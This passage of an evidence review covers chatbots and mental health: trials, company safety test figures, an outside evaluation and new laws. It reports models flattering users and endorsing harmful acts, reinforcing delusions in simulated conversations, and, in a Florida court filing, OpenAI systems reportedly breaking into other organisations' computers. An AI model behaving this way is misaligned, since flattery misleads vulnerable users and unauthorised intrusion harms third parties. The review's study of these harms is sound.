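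The participants also had more protection than ordinary users. The team's software checked each reply and replaced potentially harmful ones before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1 per cent) would have received at least one such reply. The result is reassuring about a single conversation with a filtered GPT-4o, but it is little evidence about the effects of using a chatbot for months without that filter.

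### Depression after three weeks of ChatGPT

One small trial compared ChatGPT with no chatbot and measured depression. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, analysed 147 adults randomly assigned to three groups. Sixty were asked to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks. Another 44 used ChatMind, a chatbot built for therapy, and 43 used neither.

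Scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, fell by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot (*d* = −0.44, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.82 to −0.06). Researchers usually consider an improvement noticeable to a patient at about 3.3 points, so this difference falls short. Scores on a second depression questionnaire and on questionnaires about anxiety and well-being did not differ significantly between the groups.

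This is at most a hint of benefit. The team had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot as a main test, and did not correct it for the number of tests. Participants knew which group they were in, and most liked the idea of AI therapy before they started, so expectation could have improved their answers. Between 37 and 52 per cent dropped out, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

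ChatMind, the purpose-built chatbot, did about as well as ChatGPT on the PHQ-9 (*d* = −0.03 between them), but the confidence interval (−0.46 to 0.39) includes a difference as large as the whole apparent benefit of either. The result therefore doesn't establish that a general-purpose chatbot is as good as a purpose-built one.

Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, partly to avoid causing distress. They report no safety incidents, but with 60 ChatGPT users, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent.

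### What agreement does to people

Experimental evidence of harm is stronger for sycophancy than for most of the other behaviours that worry researchers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all from cases where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases.

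The models also responded to statements about harmful acts, including self-harm. In replies that clearly took a side, they endorsed the statement 47 per cent of the time. Such replies made up about a fifth of the total for a typical model, so roughly a tenth of all replies were explicit endorsements. Both figures combine 20 kinds of harm, so neither is a rate for self-harm alone.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies in points on seven-point scales.

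| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but still far larger than any effect in the four-week ChatGPT trial. Making the tone more neutral did not reduce the effects, and neither did labelling the reply as AI-written. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

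Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. The "dependence" in the title refers only to trust and willingness to return after a single exchange. The team did not follow participants to see whether they came to depend on the model.

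These settings are very different from clinical distress. The participants were thinking about quarrels, and the team measured their intentions, not their symptoms. The flattery also made people think too well of their own behaviour, whereas a depressed person is more likely to think too badly of it. The danger for that person is a chatbot that agrees they are worthless, which the experiments didn't test.

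The finding about relationships may apply better to depressed people. In the donated chat histories that Sehgal's team studied, people who were more depressed brought more of their problems with others to ChatGPT. If a chatbot's agreement makes them less willing to apologise, they could lose people they need. This is plausible, but testing it would take a trial with depressed participants.

### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

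Evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots designed as treatment. The Therabot trial described earlier reported reduced symptoms, including weight concerns. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* reports a randomised trial in people with tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. Over two months, average PHQ-9 scores fell from 10.0 to 8.1 among users of Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and from 12.0 to 8.9 among users of Tinnibot. The waiting-list group hardly changed (9.3 to 9.6).

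Pooled results from such trials are less certain. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combines 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants. The average effect was a moderate reduction in depression (a standardised difference of −0.46), but the 95 per cent confidence interval, −1.02 to 0.10, includes zero. (The paper also gives a *p*-value of 0.01, which doesn't fit that interval.) Results varied so much between trials that a new one in a similar setting could plausibly find anything from a large benefit to a moderate worsening.

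In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, chatbots reduced depression by 0.53 standard deviations compared with self-help reading, but by only 0.19 compared with a waiting list. One would expect the opposite, since people on a waiting list get no treatment. The comparison groups came from different trials, so differences in the participants or chatbots probably explain the result. The two trials that compared chatbots with conventional care showed no significant difference, but this is too little evidence to conclude that chatbots are as good.

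Studies without a comparison group are even weaker, because people often download a mental health app when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026) followed users of Ash through their first four weeks and present their findings as preliminary support for such tools. Two of them work for the company that makes Ash.

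### Why the benefits may not carry over

Purpose-built chatbots may help for reasons that don't apply to ChatGPT. Many follow a set course of exercises, whereas users of a general-purpose chatbot decide what to talk about. Diel and colleagues note that trials also tend to add safeguards or supervision.

Varadarajan and colleagues cite evidence that people use self-guided mental health programs much less in ordinary life than in trials, which would make the real benefits smaller. General-purpose chatbots raise partly the opposite concern, because the people in the worst reported cases talked to them for far longer than any trial participant did.

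Trials usually exclude people at high risk, so researchers know most about people who were fairly well to begin with. A chatbot could slightly improve the mood of most users and still be dangerous to someone who is suicidal, and a trial without suicidal participants would detect only the improvement.

No randomised trial appears to have tested a general-purpose chatbot in people with suicidal thoughts, self-harm, eating disorders or substance use disorders. For depression, there is the pilot study with 60 ChatGPT users, none of whom were in psychiatric treatment.

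Larger trials could fill some of these gaps, but the rarest harms would remain very hard to detect. Suppose that 1 in 200 people in a trial would attempt suicide within a year, and that a chatbot raised the rate by half, from 0.5 to 0.75 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual threshold for significance, researchers would need roughly:

people per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

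Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The experiment would need about 15,600 people per group, or 31,200 in total, followed for a year. That is about three times as many as took part in all the experiments with general-purpose models in this section. Detecting a smaller increase, such as 10 per cent, would require more than 600,000 people.

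## Changes by companies and lawmakers and their measured effects

Companies have changed their chatbots without waiting for trials on this scale. OpenAI and Anthropic release new models and safety features every few months, and both publish figures on how much the replies have improved. The companies are evaluating their own products, which is a good reason for caution, but nobody else can compare what a chatbot wrote to real users before and after a change.

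### OpenAI's results from October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that new safeguards, including an update to ChatGPT's then-default model, GPT-5, had cut non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent in actual use. Clinicians who rated replies in difficult conversations on the subject (*n* = 630) found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations that the company had picked because models were likely to fail in them.

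OpenAI counts a reply as compliant if it fully meets the standards in the company's own guides to good and bad behaviour. A non-compliant reply could therefore be anything from encouragement of suicide to a kind message that leaves something out, and the 65 per cent figure doesn't show which of these became rarer. OpenAI also didn't give the starting rate, so the fall could have been, for example, from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent.

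OpenAI uses the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model's measured performance can improve without it getting better at anything the guides don't cover.

The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between two models rather than create one. Bias is a bigger concern, because clinicians who knew which replies came from the new model might have rated them more favourably, and OpenAI doesn't mention hiding this from them.

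OpenAI gives more detail in the system card for this update, a document that reports a developer's safety tests of a model. The main measure is whether a reply avoids content that OpenAI's policies disallow, as graded by a language model. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent. The October announcement has almost the same figures for "compliant" replies on that subject, so in this test, at least, "compliant" seems to mean only that the reply contained nothing disallowed.

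OpenAI again published scores for both versions in the card for its next model, GPT-5.1. The table shows the percentage of replies without disallowed content.

| Test | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User intends self-harm | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| User wants self-harm instructions | 85.8 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Mental health (such as psychosis or mania) | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
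| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |

In the earlier card, the score for users who intend self-harm rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent between August and October. The later card repeated the comparison and showed no improvement. OpenAI warned that its new tests might change, and a six-point gain that disappears when the comparison is repeated is weak evidence. The gains on psychosis and emotional reliance are far too large to dismiss for this reason, although GPT-5.1 Instant lost a little of both gains.

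### Carrying a warning from one chat to the next

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which let ChatGPT take account of suicidal intent that a user expressed in an earlier chat. They work roughly like this:

1. After a conversation with signs of serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about what happened.
2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and does not use it as general memory or to personalise other chats.
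3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which the note is relevant, the system makes it available to ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT interprets the new message in the light of the note, and can try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up within a single conversation. It reports that safe replies on suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent in long conversations and by 39 per cent across separate ones. It did not give the starting levels, but simple arithmetic puts a ceiling on them. Safe replies can't exceed 100 per cent, so if the 50 per cent is a relative gain:

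starting level ≤ 100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67 per cent

Before the changes, ChatGPT passed at most about 72 per cent of the tests across conversations, so it failed more than a quarter of them. It also failed at least a third of the long tests. If OpenAI reported the gains in percentage points, the failure rates were even higher. The 50 per cent gain could have raised the pass rate from 60 to 90 per cent or only from 20 to 30. The tests used deliberately hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be lower.

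Graders gave the notes 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT wary of a person who was never at risk. OpenAI says adding the notes made no meaningful difference to which replies users preferred in everyday chats. That is reassuring about the average user but is little evidence about the few with a wrong note. The system covers self-harm and harm to others, so it may not help someone who reveals an eating disorder in one chat and asks for a diet in the next.

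### Alerting another person

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name another adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user appears to be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the contact has a week to accept the invitation. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send an alert, aiming to finish its review within an hour. The alert gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in with the user, but does not quote the chat.

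The feature extends the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts about acute distress.

Privacy is an obvious objection, since strangers may read very personal messages. OpenAI responds that adults choose to take part, get a warning first and can remove the contact at any time. These protections work less well for teenagers, who may be hiding their distress from the parent who would get the alert.

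False alarms are harder to address. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe a debate among clinicians about whether to assign levels of suicide risk at all. People rated "low risk" may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and unnecessary treatment may harm people rated "high risk" who have already recovered. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four in every 100 people at high risk kill themselves over the next couple of years.

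OpenAI's response is to have people review the alerts, which should remove the most obvious mistakes, but reviewers can't predict who will harm themselves. A false alarm is also less serious than one that sends an ambulance or the police, because it leads to an awkward phone call from a friend. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. People who avoid helplines because they fear the police or a hospital stay may also find an alert to a friend easier to accept.

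The feature may miss many of the people who most need it. Someone who confides in ChatGPT to avoid worrying their sister has little reason to nominate her, and users with suicidal thoughts were already divided over being transferred to a human.

### Age prediction and changes of model

OpenAI also estimates users' ages and applies stricter rules to those it believes are under 18. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the stricter rules cover eating disorders and emotional reliance, among other subjects. Teenagers mistaken for adults get the adult rules, and adults mistaken for teenagers may have to hand over more personal data to prove their age. In September 2025 Altman acknowledged that asking some adults for identification compromised their privacy, but argued that protecting teenagers was worth it.

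Anthropic bans minors from Claude.ai, but those it doesn't detect can still use it. Its software flags users who mention being under 18, and in December 2025 the company was developing a way to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that Claude provided crisis resources when users signalled suicidal thoughts, but judged it unsafe and unreliable for teenagers' mental health support.

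Another of OpenAI's measures moves sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer. A false alarm does little more than change the tone of the conversation, although someone attached to a particular model may resent being moved. Deciding which model is safer is harder. In the GPT-5.1 card, the slower GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.9 per cent with users who intended self-harm, better than the October version of GPT-5. But it scored only 46.6 per cent on the mental health test, compared with 94.4 per cent for the October version. A model chosen because it responds well to suicidal users could therefore fail users with psychosis if everyone in distress is sent to it.

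### Claude's results and the 2026 system cards

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from several kinds of test of Claude, all run without the standing instructions that Claude receives in its own app. In the hardest test, a newer model picked up real conversations partway through. Users had shared these conversations as feedback, and older Claude models had sometimes replied badly in them. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own, which makes changing direction harder. The table shows the percentage of appropriate replies or conversations.

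| Test on suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Conversation of several turns | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36 | 73 | 91 |

Opus 4.1 scored 97 per cent on single messages but failed almost half of the longer scenarios. A company that published only the single-message score would be reporting accurately but leaving out the failures in longer scenarios.

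Anthropic ran a similar continuation test for sycophancy, and Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10 per cent of the time. The company had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 37 per cent, but its pushback could feel excessive to users. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.5's low score partly to its decision to make that model push back less than Haiku 4.5.

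Later results went up and down. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94 per cent on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64 per cent for Opus 4.6. It attributes the gain to updated graders, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better replies and how much from changes in grading.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in Claude's app. This kind of fix is quick, but it doesn't automatically protect people who use the same model through another company's product. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the company for disclosing the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline, though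 Anthropic did disclose it in the opening summary of the card's safety findings. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the app's instructions again helped.

OpenAI's self-harm scores improved over the same year. In a comparison that OpenAI published in August 2026, 84.6 per cent of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies to difficult self-harm prompts were acceptable, as were 84.4 per cent of GPT-5.5 Instant's. Updates to GPT-5.5 Instant raised its score to 87.5 per cent in May and 93.7 per cent in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4 per cent. The failure rate fell by more than half, from about 15 to under 7 per cent, mostly through the updates to GPT-5.5 Instant.

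GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was better than its predecessors at recognising self-harm risk that became clear only from the whole conversation. With protections for under-18s switched on, it also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, emotional reliance and eating disorders, with some of its largest gains on eating disorders. Anthropic has also begun testing disordered eating separately. Its Mythos Preview model handled harmful requests on the subject about as well as earlier Claude models and refused only 0.01 per cent of harmless ones.

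Most of these tests concern emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 clinicians, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. Its results could eventually show how chatbots respond to depressed users who never mention suicide.

Google doesn't appear to have published comparable before-and-after figures for Gemini, so the better evidence on its models comes from outsiders.

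### An outside check

The most useful check on the companies' claims is a set of simulated conversations that Transluce published in August 2026. It covered 77 model versions that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models encouraged suicide far less often and more often helped users connect with other people. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

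This supports the companies' claim that replies in obvious crises have improved. The evaluation wasn't fully independent of the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use, and they and Google gave Transluce special access under legal agreements. Transluce published a template of those agreements, as well as its transcripts so that others can check the grading.

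Transluce also found that, apart from crisis banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer interfaces. Cantor's team, by contrast, had found the apps much less likely to answer dangerous questions directly. Both results can be right because Cantor's team sent single questions about suicide, while Transluce graded 14 behaviours over whole conversations. Filters that stop an explicit question may do little to stop a chatbot from gradually agreeing with a delusion.

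*What ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), written for an app company, cites a published test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts.

### Laws and regulators

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services, and they must publish details of the protocol. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

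Despite its name, the law probably covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It defines a companion chatbot by its ability to give humanlike replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The exemptions include chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but general-purpose chatbots do far more than that. Anthropic seems to be preparing for the law to apply, since its published protocol contains what the law requires, including a warning that Claude may not suit some minors, even though Claude.ai is for adults.

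In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork but not to communicate therapeutically with clients. Because the law applies to what a company offers, it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker disclaims therapy, even if a conversation resembles a therapy session. The law could therefore block a chatbot built for therapy and tested in trials while leaving people free to confide in ChatGPT.

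The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025 into chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm and limit it. The inquiry covers general-purpose chatbots, since these companies include the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but it only gathers information and imposes no safety rules. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation covering safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It is not publicly known how much of that investigation concerns mental health.

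Florida is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts under consumer protection law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. According to Legal Daily's *美佛罗里达州总检察长起诉OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could hurt people, and that the chatbot's flattery keeps users talking and makes them dangerously dependent. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), the law professor Clay Calvert expects other plaintiffs to copy the suit and lawmakers to take ideas from it, whether or not it succeeds.

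On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that it would stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes a request to restrict how ChatGPT operates in the state, which cites harm to minors and incidents where OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations' computers. No ruling on the request appears to be public as of early December. A halt could help or harm suicidal users, because new models have mostly given safer replies but sometimes worse ones.

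### Whether users are better off

No company, regulator or independent researcher appears to have shown that any of these changes reduced self-harm, suicide attempts or deaths. There is also no published evidence that safety summaries or Trusted Contact led more people to get help. The companies measured their chatbots' replies, and Transluce used simulated users.

OpenAI could test whether some of its safeguards work. Even a trial of 31,200 people would involve a tiny fraction of its users, and it already introduces features gradually. If it chose at random who got a feature first, it could compare how many people in each group opened a helpline link or wrote about suicide again the following month. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the safeguards work, which makes withholding one for an experiment easier to defend. Deaths and hospital admissions would be harder to study because they require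 outside records.

Simply comparing people who have a trusted contact with people who don't would be misleading, because those who can name one probably already have more support.

From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A rise in that number could mean that chatbots were recognising more people in danger, that more people were in danger, or that chatbots were issuing more referrals to people who were not in danger, such as novelists writing about suicide.
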